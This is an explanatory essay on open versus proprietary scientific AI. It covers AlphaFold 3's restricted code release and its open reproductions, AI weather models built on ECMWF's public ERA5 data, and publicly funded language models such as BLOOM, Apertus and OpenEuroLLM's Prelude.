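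*Nature*'s policy required authors to make their code promptly available "without undue qualifications". Its editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal accepts that some data and code cannot be open. She said editors weigh many factors, "including the potential implications for biosecurity", and look for alternatives such as pseudocode. *Science* had made a similar exception for Celera's genome data.

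DeepMind's explanation was mostly commercial. It said the website struck the right balance between giving researchers access and protecting commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which reproduces part of a *Nature* news report. Isomorphic Labs was already using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs.

The journal gave biosecurity as a reason for withholding the code. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* reports that a critic searched DeepMind's statements and found that the company had never explicitly given this reason. The worry is reasonable, since a program that helps design medicines might also help design toxins. But it does not explain why a reviewer could not see the code in confidence, and six months later DeepMind let anyone download it.

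Some readers who commented on the Retraction Watch article sided with DeepMind. They said the company could have kept everything secret or charged for each prediction, and that a restricted paper was better than none. One pointed out that a dozen students could together get thousands of free predictions a month. Donald Kennedy had defended Celera's paper in much the same way at *Science*. The argument is a fairly good defence of the website and the pseudocode, which gave other scientists a lot to work with, but a poor defence of the peer review, because a journal that vouches for a paper should let its reviewers check the central claims.

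The critic in the ASBMB essay suggested that DeepMind could have posted AlphaFold 3 as a preprint, or even a blog post, and waited to publish in *Nature* until it was ready to release everything needed to reproduce the results. The journal would then have treated a large company and a university laboratory alike.

DeepMind quickly promised to release the code within six months, and did so on November 11, 2024, under a licence that forbids commercial use. Scientists also have to apply for the model's weights, which the code needs to make predictions, and only those with an academic affiliation can get them. Approval took two or three days, according to *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024). *Nature* added a note about the release to the paper. The terms also forbid training a similar model on AlphaFold 3's predictions, although DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 3 on a public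 archive that sets no such condition. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) still cites the terms dated November 9, 2024 as current.

### Have the open versions caught up?

Several groups set out to rebuild AlphaFold 3 from its published description. A team at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, described a reproduction called Protenix in January 2025, eight months after the *Nature* paper, so the letter's estimate of months of effort was about right. Scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released the open-source Boltz-2 the same year. Boltz-2 can also predict how strongly a potential drug binds to a protein, which AlphaFold 3 was not built to do.

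OpenFold, a consortium of academic scientists and companies, released a preview of OpenFold3, its version of AlphaFold 3, in October 2025. Woody Sherman, who chairs its executive committee, works for a drug company, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Companies may not use AlphaFold 3's code commercially, so they have a good reason to help build a free substitute. Merck gave away gene fragment sequences in the 1990s for a similar reason.

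*ConforNets* (2026) includes one direct comparison between OpenFold's preview and AlphaFold 3, using proteins that each take more than one shape. Each model made five predictions per protein and succeeded if at least one came close enough to the real shape.

| What the model had to predict | AlphaFold 3 website | OpenFold3 preview |
|---|---|---|
| A protein whose hidden binding site is closed | 29.4% | 30.8% |
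| The same kind of protein with the site open | 52.9% | 63.7% |
| Proteins with parts that move against each other | 56.8% | 69.5% |
| Proteins in a set called OOD60 | 36.8% | 45.3% |
| Proteins that carry molecules across membranes | 30.0% | 24.3% |
| Proteins that switch between two folds | 40.0% | 52.7% |

The comparison is too limited to show that OpenFold's preview is the better model, although it did better in five of the six tests. AlphaFold 3 could be run only once because the website limits use, and each test has just 30 to 42 proteins. With 34 proteins and a success rate of 53 percent, chance alone gives an uncertainty of about 9 percentage points (the square root of 0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 34), nearly as large as most of the gaps. The team behind the comparison treats it only as a check that the two models perform similarly. Proteins with several shapes are also a known weakness of AlphaFold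 3. Its paper gives the example of cereblon, which is open when nothing is attached to it but which AlphaFold 3 always predicted as closed.

In May 2026 Biohub, a research institute founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released ESMFold2, a fully open-source model. Biohub says the model beats AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins fit together, including antibodies and their targets, and has used it to build a free atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that other scientists were impressed but had reservations. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University wondered how well ESMFold2 would do on proteins unlike any already known, a weakness of the first ESMFold. Sergey Ovchinnikov of MIT said Biohub had not compared it directly with some other strong open models.

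Open models had roughly caught up with AlphaFold 3 by late 2026, about two and a half years after its publication. The main doubt is about antibodies, which AlphaFold 3 predicts more accurately the more attempts it makes, even up to 1,000. A comparison can therefore change with how much computing each model is allowed.

### A successor that nobody can reproduce

On February 10, 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced its "drug design engine", IsoDDE. Isomorphic Labs (2026) says that it is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at placing small molecules in proteins very different from its training examples. On a test of 334 antibody structures, it made highly accurate predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, which implies that AlphaFold 3 did so about 8.6 times as often as Boltz-2. If that is right, at least one of the leading open models was still far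 behind AlphaFold 3 on antibodies at the start of 2026. Isomorphic Labs ran the test itself, so the comparison may not be entirely fair to its competitors.

The company published a 27-page technical report that explains little about how the system works. Its president, Max Jaderberg, said the models were "profoundly different" from other efforts but that the company had no plans to reveal how, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who is helping to build open versions of AlphaFold, called the system a major advance but said, "The problem, of course, is that we know nothing of the details."

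Outsiders disagree about whether Isomorphic Labs' advantage lies in its methods or its data. Diego del Alamo, who works at the drug company Takeda, noted that Isomorphic had made extensive efforts to work with drug companies and might have gained access to their private structures. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubted that private data had been essential, because his team was still making progress with public data. Open models can probably catch up again if Corso is right, but they may not be able to if private structures made the difference, just as other laboratories could not match Myriad's interpretations without its patients' data.

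University scientists can still win in the open contest. At the 2026 CASP in Rome, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, China, came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best result, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua based on information from the Tianjin centre. The report does not say whether Isomorphic Labs took part, so the result does not show how close the public side is to IsoDDE.

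### Why the deposit rule held and the release of methods weakened

The wwPDB kept its archive free even when companies used it to build products they would not share. Experimenters kept depositing structures, and the deposition rule grew to cover preprints. The rule did not apply to DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, which predicted structures instead of solving them by experiment, so the race tested the public side's commitment to sharing more than the company's. The archive is still essential to newcomers. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that general-purpose AI coding agents could predict structures reasonably well with access to public databases and much worse without it.

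Releasing a method along with the paper was a newer and looser norm. DeepMind followed it fully enough in 2021 for others to run AlphaFold 2. In 2024 it released AlphaFold 3's code six months after the paper, with restrictions, and only after a public protest. Isomorphic Labs released nothing that would let anyone repeat its work on IsoDDE. Over the same period, academic groups and several companies and charities continued to publish their code, so the norm weakened mainly among the firms with the most to sell.

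The norms of depositing structures and sharing code both depended on journals, but journals had much more power over crystallographers. A crystallographer needs to publish papers to have a career, and nearly every journal requires the same deposit. *Nature*'s editors could make exceptions to the code policy case by case, and they wanted a paper that would attract enormous attention. Isomorphic Labs did not need a journal and released a technical report instead. This was close to what critics of AlphaFold 3 had asked for, since a company that would not share its methods did not get a peer-reviewed paper. But other scientists learned less from the report than from the AlphaFold 3 paper, whose pseudocode had let them build their own versions. Stricter journals would make published claims easier to trust, but they might also lead companies to publish less.

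The deposit rule has a similar limit. It applies only to published structures, whoever paid for the work, and drug companies can solve a structure and use it to design a medicine without publishing it. Isomorphic Labs has said it will try to license data from others. Its agreements with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis could be worth billions of pounds, and it has already built versions of IsoDDE for its partners that draw on different data.

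## AI weather models and the European forecasting centre

Between 2022 and 2024, Huawei and Google DeepMind built weather models that beat the best public forecasts in the world. They trained the models on free data from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which made those forecasts, much as DeepMind had trained AlphaFold on a public archive. ECMWF kept its data free. In 2025 it put its own machine-learning model into daily use and opened the rest of its forecasts to everyone.

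### How weather services share data

Weather crosses borders, so forecasting a country's weather for next week requires measurements from the other side of the world. Governments exchange them through the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states and territories. The WMO says free exchange has been its "bedrock" since it was founded more than 70 years ago.

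In October 2021 WMO members replaced several older resolutions with a single data policy. Under the policy (WMO, 2021), members "shall" share core data free of charge and with no conditions on use. Core data include observations from a basic global network, the satellite data that forecasting needs, and the output of designated global forecasting centres. Members "should" also share a wider set of recommended data, but may attach conditions to it, such as limits on commercial use. Companies get the same free access to core data as governments and universities.

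The policy sets no penalties and gives governments some discretion over how and how much they share. It works mainly because each weather service needs the others' data, and the members acknowledged in the text that the exchange could not last without reciprocity. Companies are not members, so they receive the data without any duty to share.

Within this system, a smaller group of 23 member states and 12 co-operating states funds ECMWF, a shared forecasting centre whose supercomputer in Bologna, Italy, predicts the world's weather up to 15 days ahead. ECMWF used to charge many users outside the national weather services, at rates it set with its member states. According to ECMWF, its Council voted unanimously in December 2020 to start releasing forecasts under an open licence. When the firms began work on their models, the centre's reconstructions of past weather were already free, but much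 of its current output was not.

### Solving equations and learning from the past

A traditional forecast begins with data assimilation, in which a computer combines the latest observations with the previous forecast to estimate the present state of the whole atmosphere, including places with no instruments. Forecasters call this estimate the analysis. A supercomputer then divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations for air movement, heat and moisture in short time steps. Anything smaller than a box, such as a single cloud, needs an approximate formula.

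ECMWF's most detailed forecast used boxes about 9 kilometres wide and took about an hour to predict ten days. Small errors in the analysis grow quickly, so the Centre also ran an ensemble of 50 forecasts with slightly different starting points. If 40 of them predict a storm in a city, the storm is likely.

Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, write the forecasting problem as a product of two probabilities:

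P(weather now and later | observations) = P(weather now | observations) × P(later weather | weather now)

The private models replace only the last step, the forecast itself. They start from a traditional weather centre's analysis, which estimates the current state of the atmosphere, and predict what comes next using patterns learned from past weather.

DeepMind's GraphCast predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago. It makes a ten-day forecast by repeating this step 40 times, using its own predictions as input for the next step. Each state has 227 values at each of about a million points, or about 236 million numbers in total. Training adjusted the network's parameters to reduce the squared error between its predictions and what actually happened. This took about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips, but one chip can then produce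 a ten-day forecast in less than a minute.

### Why ERA5 mattered

A network that learns this way needs decades of complete, consistent weather maps. Raw observations have gaps, especially over the oceans. The Centre keeps upgrading its forecasting model, so a difference between two years in its archive of daily analyses may come from the weather or from the software.

A reanalysis solves this problem by running all the old observations through one version of a modern system. ECMWF's fifth reanalysis, ERA5, uses the version that the Centre ran in 2016. It estimates the weather for every hour over more than 60 years, on a grid with points about 28 kilometres apart at the equator. The full dataset exceeds two petabytes (two million gigabytes), and anyone can download it from the European Union's Copernicus climate service.

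Huawei's team downloaded 43 years of ERA5, the Centre's reanalysis of past weather, and trained its network on 39 of them, or 341,880 hourly snapshots. GraphCast trained on the same 39 years, and GenCast, DeepMind's later model, on 40. According to ECMWF, the vast majority of learned weather models rely on ERA5 and on the Centre's daily analysis. A company as rich as Google might have produced its own reanalysis, but only from observations that governments had collected.

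### The results

In November 2022, Bi, Xie and colleagues announced in *Pangu-Weather* that Huawei's model had ended the debate over whether AI could beat physics-based forecasting. GraphCast followed a month later, and GenCast appeared in *Nature* in December 2024.

| Model | Opponent | Result | Test year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather (Huawei) | ECMWF's single forecast | Lower error on every variable tested, typically by 10% | 2018 |
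| GraphCast (DeepMind) | ECMWF's most detailed single forecast | Better on 90.3% of 1,380 targets | 2018 |
| GenCast (DeepMind) | ECMWF's ensemble of 50 forecasts | Significantly better on 97.2% of 1,320 targets | 2019 |

A target is one quantity, such as temperature at a certain height, forecast a set time ahead. GraphCast's targets cover 69 quantities at 20 times over ten days. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) found in *GraphCast* that most of the targets on which the model did worse were in the stratosphere, far above the weather that people experience. When they excluded the two highest levels, the model was significantly better on 99.7 percent of the remaining targets.

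Huawei's team had toned down its claim by the time *Nature* published the work in July 2023. In *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023) claimed to outperform ECMWF "on reanalysis data" and called their comparison on tropical cyclones somewhat unfair. Pangu-Weather's three-day forecasts of cyclone position were off by 120 kilometres on average, compared with 162 kilometres for ECMWF's. But Pangu-Weather started from the ERA5 reanalysis, while ECMWF's forecasts started from the analysis available on the day.

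The starting point matters because ERA5's estimate for midnight uses observations from up to nine hours later, which no forecaster has at midnight. DeepMind's team therefore started GraphCast only at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., when ERA5 uses observations from up to three hours later, as ECMWF's own analysis does. GraphCast still outperformed ECMWF's forecasts, so its advantage did not come from having later observations.

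The usual score, the square root of the average squared error, also favours vague forecasts. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 20 metres per second to one of two towns, with equal probability, and leave the other calm. A forecast that picks a town is either exactly right or wrong by 20 in both places, so its average squared error is 200 and its score is about 14. A forecast of 10 for both towns is always wrong by 10, so it gets a better score of 10 even though it describes weather that cannot happen. Networks trained on squared error learn to make compromises like this, and their maps get blurrier for later dates. Lam and colleagues checked how much this had helped by blurring both forecasts, each by the amount that gave it the best score. GraphCast still scored better on 88 percent of the targets.

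The AI models' lead was real, but smoother forecasts can understate a storm's peak intensity, and Bi and colleagues warned that theirs might underestimate extremes. GraphCast predicted extreme heat better than ECMWF five and ten days ahead but worse 12 hours ahead.

DeepMind built GenCast to solve the blurring. It starts from random noise and refines it into one sharp, plausible state of the weather. Different noise gives a different forecast, so 50 runs make an ensemble. The team tested it on heat and wind so extreme that a given place sees them about once in seven years. GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble on these too, though for wind the difference was not significant beyond a week.

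The tests still left out a good deal. Pangu-Weather did not predict rain, and DeepMind excluded rain from the headline results for GraphCast and GenCast because ERA5's rainfall data are unreliable. All three models worked on the 28-kilometre grid, and DeepMind's comparisons put ECMWF's forecasts on that grid too. Each of its squares covers about six squares in ECMWF's most detailed forecast, so the scores reflected little of that forecast's fine detail. The cyclone tests of GraphCast and GenCast measured where storms went, not how strong they became.

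### ECMWF builds its own

From 2023, ECMWF ran the firms' models on its own daily analysis and published their charts beside its own, so that forecasters could judge them on current weather. It then built the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), training it first on ERA5 and then on several years of the Centre's more recent analyses. A single-forecast version went into operation on February 25, 2025, and an ensemble of 51 forecasts followed on July 1. Both run alongside the physics-based system. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20 percent over that system and said that an AIFS forecast uses about a thousandth of the energy.

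After the first year, Haiden and Chevallier reported in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS's errors were typically 5 to 15 percent lower than the physics-based system's in forecasts for the days ahead. Rain forecasts improved by about 10 percent, equivalent to reaching the same accuracy half a day to a day earlier. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) attributes much of the improvement in rain forecasts to limits that keep the output physically consistent. AIFS also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately but underestimates their strength, so the physics-based system is still better at forecasting a storm's intensity.

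ECMWF's technical advisory committee judged in October 2025 that AIFS performed much like "several other machine learning forecasts", so the public side had roughly caught up within three years of the first GraphCast paper. ECMWF had two advantages that Myriad's rivals lacked. It already owned the best data, and the firms had published their designs. The committee's view may be out of date, since ECMWF released a second version of AIFS in May 2026 and Google has replaced GenCast with WeatherNext 2.

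### Opening the forecasts

On October 1, 2025, a year ahead of schedule, ECMWF put its whole catalogue of real-time forecasts under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY) that lets anyone reuse the data, and sell products made from them, as long as they credit the source. The data are free, and users can download a subset on a 25-kilometre grid at no charge, but they may have to pay for delivery of the full catalogue. The Centre planned to add its 9-kilometre forecasts to the free subset later in 2026, with a two-hour delay.

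ECMWF (2025) gave three reasons for the change: open science, international collaboration and resilience to a changing climate, including support for a UN campaign to extend early warnings to everyone. It did not mention competition from technology companies. The Council had voted to open the Centre's data almost two years before Huawei announced Pangu-Weather, so competition did not cause the decision. At most, it may have encouraged the Centre to finish the change early. ECMWF kept to the decision even after firms were beating it with its own data.

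### What the firms released

DeepMind published GraphCast's code and weights, but on more restrictive terms than ECMWF's. *DeepMind GraphCast*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a licence for the weights that forbids commercial use and requires adapted versions to carry the same terms. A start-up could therefore sell forecasts based on ECMWF's open data but not forecasts from GraphCast, which DeepMind had trained on ECMWF's data.

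In 2026 Google dropped its restriction on commercial use for its newest model, WeatherNext 2. It released the code under the Apache licence and offers the weights for download. DataNorth's *Google DeepMind open sources WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones* reports that the weights carry the same CC BY licence that ECMWF uses. Google also publishes forecasts from its operational version of GenCast, according to *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025).

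Google's terms for its weather models loosened over time, while its terms for AlphaFold tightened with each new system. One likely reason is that a drug company can earn a great deal from a better protein model that nobody else has, while a weather model has to compete with good forecasts that governments give away. ECMWF's licence requires users to credit the centre but not to give access to what they build, so Google is free to be less open with its next model.

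Public agencies have used the releases. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) describes a version of the model adapted using Canadian government data. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) built its own AI forecasting system from GraphCast, which it retrained on American analyses.

### An upgrade that made the private models worse

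In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system, which changed the analysis that every model at the Centre starts from. In *Farewell to the external AI models*, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) describe how, before the upgrade, they ran each learned model on two months of weather from both the old analysis and the new one. The physics-based forecasts improved. Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet were about as good as before, but GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the first version of AIFS got worse. GraphCast, for instance, became too cold over north-eastern Europe and Russia, possibly because the upgrade treats sea ice differently.

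The models that got worse had all gone through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on the Centre's recent analyses. This makes a model more accurate in daily use but also dependent on one version of the analysis. ECMWF had prototype data from the new system and used them to retrain AIFS before the change. Even so, ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the new version predicts near-surface temperatures less well over Arctic sea ice and in parts of the tropics.

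ECMWF then stopped running the firms' models. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues gave the loss of accuracy as one reason. They also noted that Aurora and Pangu-Weather do not forecast rain, and that the teams behind GraphCast and FourCastNet had moved on to newer models. They cited the growing choice of learned models from public weather services in Germany, Canada and the United States. They thanked the firms, whose open releases had helped the profession trust this kind of forecast and had inspired AIFS. Anyone can still run the old models on ECMWF's open data.

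The upgrade showed how much the private models still depend on the public system. A firm with a finished model needs a new analysis several times a day, and a change ECMWF makes for good scientific reasons can degrade the firm's forecasts. ECMWF has not used this dependence as leverage, and its open licence would make that hard.

### Who pays for the observations

AI weather models greatly reduced the cost of computing a forecast, which was already the cheapest part of forecasting. Governments still pay for most of the satellites, weather balloons and ground stations, and for the supercomputers that turn their measurements into the analysis from which a forecast starts. A firm can now sell forecasts while spending very little on observations or analysis.

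The firms' use of the data does the public little direct harm, since a downloaded copy of ERA5 leaves the original intact, but it could weaken political support for public forecasting. If people get their forecasts from a technology company's app, governments may wonder why they fund a weather service, and the observations could shrink along with its budget. The private models would then get worse too, but no single firm would have much reason to pay for a network that its competitors could use for free.

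ECMWF's main protection against this is its licence, which requires users to credit the centre. Emma Pidduck, who coordinates its data policy, said that attribution "supports continued public investment" in open forecasting. Attribution may help officials defend a budget, but a line of small print in an app is unlikely to change public opinion.

The firms reply that they give value back. Lam and colleagues argued that cheap, accurate forecasts would help people and industries make better decisions. They also acknowledged that their method depends on data from traditional forecasting and should not replace it. ECMWF, NOAA and others now forecast better partly because of the models the firms released, which supports the firms' reply. DeepMind also worked with the US National Hurricane Center and the UK Met Office on its cyclone model. But none of this pays for observations such as those from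 weather balloons, and the firms decide how much to give.

WMO's guidelines ask for only a little more. They note that open public data favour private companies, and conclude that companies should "consider reciprocal approaches to data sharing, where economically justified", which lets companies decline on economic grounds. The guidelines are firmer about observations that companies make and sell to governments, which is a growing business. Members that buy core data from a company should make sure that the licence allows free exchange with every other country. A weather service can insist on that in the contract, though it will probably have to pay more.

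## Publicly funded language models against commercial laboratories

Companies took an early lead in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and public projects followed. In genomics, spaceflight, protein structure and weather forecasting, by contrast, firms caught up with work that public institutions had begun. No public project has matched the best commercial language models, or even the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. But public projects have documented their training data and respected website owners' objections to the use of their content more carefully than most companies, which disclosed less as competition grew.

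### What a large language model needs

To train a language model, developers collect text, much of it from the web, filter it and split it into tokens, which are short words or parts of words. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to reduce the errors. The resulting base model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Post-training on examples of good answers teaches it to follow instructions.

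Pretraining takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a developer with a fixed amount of computing should use about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers now use far more, because a smaller model trained on more tokens takes less computing to run. The table applies the formula to three public models and one that Meta released in 2024.

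| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations (10^24) | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 2 | 0.4 | 384 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta), 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 38 | about 16,000 |
| Apertus, 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 6 | up to 4,096 |
| Prelude, 2026 | 9 billion | 10 trillion | 1,100 | 0.5 | 1,024 |

The chips are of different generations, so their numbers are only a rough guide. A developer also needs computing time for trial runs, because the final run is too expensive to repeat. It also needs engineers who have trained large models before, and companies have hired many of them.

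### BLOOM, an open answer to GPT-3

In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, but sold access to it instead of releasing it. The following year Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing site, organised BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers who wanted a model of that size that anyone could study. French research agencies gave it computing time worth about €3 million. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the resulting model trained for 3.5 months on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government.

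BigScience built its own dataset, ROOTS, which covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Participants, many of whom spoke the languages, chose and documented the sources of about 62 percent of the text, and the rest came from a filtered web crawl. BigScience published a large part of ROOTS, and in July 2022 it released BLOOM's weights under a licence that forbade certain uses, such as giving medical advice, and required anyone who shared a modified version to pass the restrictions on.

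In a Stanford comparison of 30 models later that year, BLOOM did about as well as the original GPT-3, which was two years older, and worse than OpenAI's newer models. One reason was that BigScience had started training just before DeepMind published its finding that models should have about 20 training tokens per parameter. BLOOM had about two. The same computing would have been better used to train a model with about 57 billion parameters, a third of BLOOM's size, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. ROOTS held only about 350 billion tokens, so careful data selection would have become a constraint.

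The choice of languages also lowered BLOOM's scores on tests that were mostly in English, though it served speakers of other languages better. Only about 30 percent of ROOTS, its training corpus, was in English, so BLOOM was trained on some 110 billion English tokens, compared with more than 250 billion for GPT-3.

BLOOM did not become a widely used product. ChatGPT appeared four months after BLOOM's release, and in early 2023 Meta's first Llama models, which were smaller and better, became the usual starting point for people adapting a model. BigScience was set up to last about a year, so nobody was responsible for building a successor.

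Its working methods lasted longer. BigCode, a follow-up project by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, collected computer code under permissive licences and let programmers have their code removed. Both of the newer European models in the table trained on BigCode's data. The image generator Stable Diffusion and others also imitated the licence, but the newer public projects chose the Apache licence, which sets no limits on use.

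### Apertus and its data rules

In September 2025 two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus (Latin for "open"), a language model in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained it on the centre's Alps supercomputer. According to SWI swissinfo.ch, the Swiss government is giving the Swiss AI Initiative, the wider programme behind the model, 20 million francs until 2028.

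*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a more open release than BLOOM's. The release includes the weights, the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the scripts that rebuild the training data, so outsiders can check nearly every step.

The team also adopted a stricter rule on consent than the law clearly required. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. Many added blocks against AI companies only after 2022, when crawlers had already copied their pages. Most developers that respect the file at all check it at the moment of crawling. The Apertus team applied the newer refusals to the older copies:

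1. It ranked websites by how much text they contributed and took the top million English sites and the top million others.
2. It downloaded each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025.
3. If the file blocked AI crawlers, it deleted the blocked content from all the web data collected between 2013 and 2024.
4. If there was no file, or the site had gone offline, it kept the text.

This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of those in other languages. The rule protects whoever runs the website, so it does not help an author whose book someone else has posted on an unrestricted site.

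To stop the model from reciting its training data, the team used a technique called the Goldfish objective, which ignored the model's errors on about one in 50 of the 15 trillion pretraining tokens. Because the model never learned those tokens, it has to guess at each gap when it starts to recite a passage, and it usually departs from the original text. To test this, the team planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, some of them 128 times, and found that the model still did not reproduce them word for word.

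Hernández-Cano and colleagues reported that Apertus was the strongest fully open model of its size on multilingual tests. Their own tests also put the 70-billion-parameter model well behind open-weight models of similar size, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Ibrahim (2026) recounts in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that some users called it "unusable" within weeks. Federico Magnolfi, of the Swiss AI company Artificialy, estimated that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

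In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which can also process images and audio. It was the same model pretrained on 2 trillion more tokens for the large version and 4 trillion more for the small one, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*. Artificialy found it much better, but still behind other open-weight models at carrying out multi-step tasks by itself. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested it for a city information service, thought it followed instructions better but too often went beyond its sources, and had not used it for clients.

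Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Its best uses fit that aim. The canton of Ticino runs it on its own machines to translate sensitive documents, including those of its migration office, without sending them to a commercial provider. AI Singapore, a national programme, adapted it for Southeast Asian languages because it wanted to know exactly what data had gone into the model. Apertus has been downloaded more than four million times, but its community lead knows of only about 70 deployments outside the project, so downloads are a poor measure of use.

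### What the data rules cost

Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that developers of truly open models probably cannot use some data, and that this affects performance. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy called the resulting gap slight, and the available figures support his view.

In DeepMind's formula, the part of a model's error that more data can remove shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of tokens raised to the power 0.28. Losing 8 percent of the text makes that part about 2.4 percent larger (0.92^−0.28). An effect that small cannot account for a two-year delay. However, the formula includes only the number of tokens, not their content. Members of the Apertus team tested the effect of content separately in 2025 by training small models with and without the blocked pages. General knowledge hardly suffered without those pages, but performance fell in specialised fields such as biomedicine,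 where large publishers had opted out.

The rules may have hurt performance more in post-training, where the team also excluded data without permissive licences. Many developers improve their models cheaply by training them on the answers of stronger ones, but the terms of commercial models often forbid this. Apertus is weakest in programming, mathematics and reasoning, which depend heavily on post-training. Nobody has published a measurement of the rules' effect on its performance.

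Limited resources probably explain more of the gap. Apertus used about a sixth of the computing that Meta had used for Llama 3.1 a year earlier. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that the tight schedule kept them from finding the best learning rate, a setting that controls how fast the model changes during training. They also tried a less precise number format that sped up training by 26 percent, but the model's errors jumped after about 300 billion tokens and they had to switch back. A commercial laboratory would normally find such problems in trial runs. The Apertus team had 17 core members, three leads and dozens of other contributors, and it already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing for research.

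### OpenEuroLLM and the national projects

OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of European universities, computing centres and companies, started work in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, of which the European Union is paying about €20 million. It promised that its models would be "truly open", including their data, and would comply with EU regulations.

OpenEuroLLM released its first model, Prelude 9B, on December 3, 2026. Its paper *Prelude 9B* reports that the model was trained on Leonardo, a European supercomputer in Bologna, and that its design closely follows Qwen 3 by the Chinese company Alibaba. About 80 percent of the training data was English text, mathematics and code, and the rest covered some 35 languages. Apertus had devoted around 40 percent of its training data to languages other than English.

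Prelude took slightly more computing than BLOOM had four years earlier. OpenEuroLLM reports that Prelude ranks among the best open models on multilingual tests and is broadly competitive in English with fully open models of a similar size. The comparison leaves out the much larger commercial models. The consortium calls Prelude experimental and is preparing a model with 32 billion parameters.

The release almost completely meets the promise of openness. The consortium published the weights, the code, the training logs and the data, except for the data from the last phase, which it was still preparing. Cornelißen (2026), in *Prelude 9B*, notes that the consortium also supplied the summary of training data that EU law requires. Its announcement did not mention a retroactive removal of blocked websites like the one the Apertus team had carried out, so the two projects may differ in how they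 handle consent.

Apertus and OpenEuroLLM differ on safety. The Apertus team filtered out the most toxic 5 percent of its web text in nine languages and trained its assistant to handle controversial topics according to a written charter. OpenEuroLLM released Prelude as a base model with no safety training and warned people not to use it as a chatbot until someone had added that training. A version with post-training was due within weeks. The risk is small for a model this weak, but releasing a more capable model this way would be harder to defend, because nobody can recall weights after release.

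Prelude, a public project, depends on companies for data as well as design. One of its main sources of web text is a dataset that the chipmaker Nvidia filtered and published. By contrast, DeepMind, a private company, built AlphaFold and GraphCast on public data.

Several governments are funding their own smaller models. Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs has published PLLuM, one version of which has 12 billion parameters, and France has supported OpenLLM France, which developed the Luciole family of models. Splitting the money this way helps each country's language but makes it harder for any project to afford a large training run.

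### The Genesis Mission

The United States chose to work with the commercial laboratories. In November 2025 the White House announced the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, since updated) describes the mission as combining the department's supercomputers, scientific data and AI into a single system.

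The US Genesis Mission is far larger than the European projects. Washenko's *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (2026) reports $5 billion in funding, with several agencies contributing. The first year's cohort included 297 research projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is taking money from other research to pay for it.

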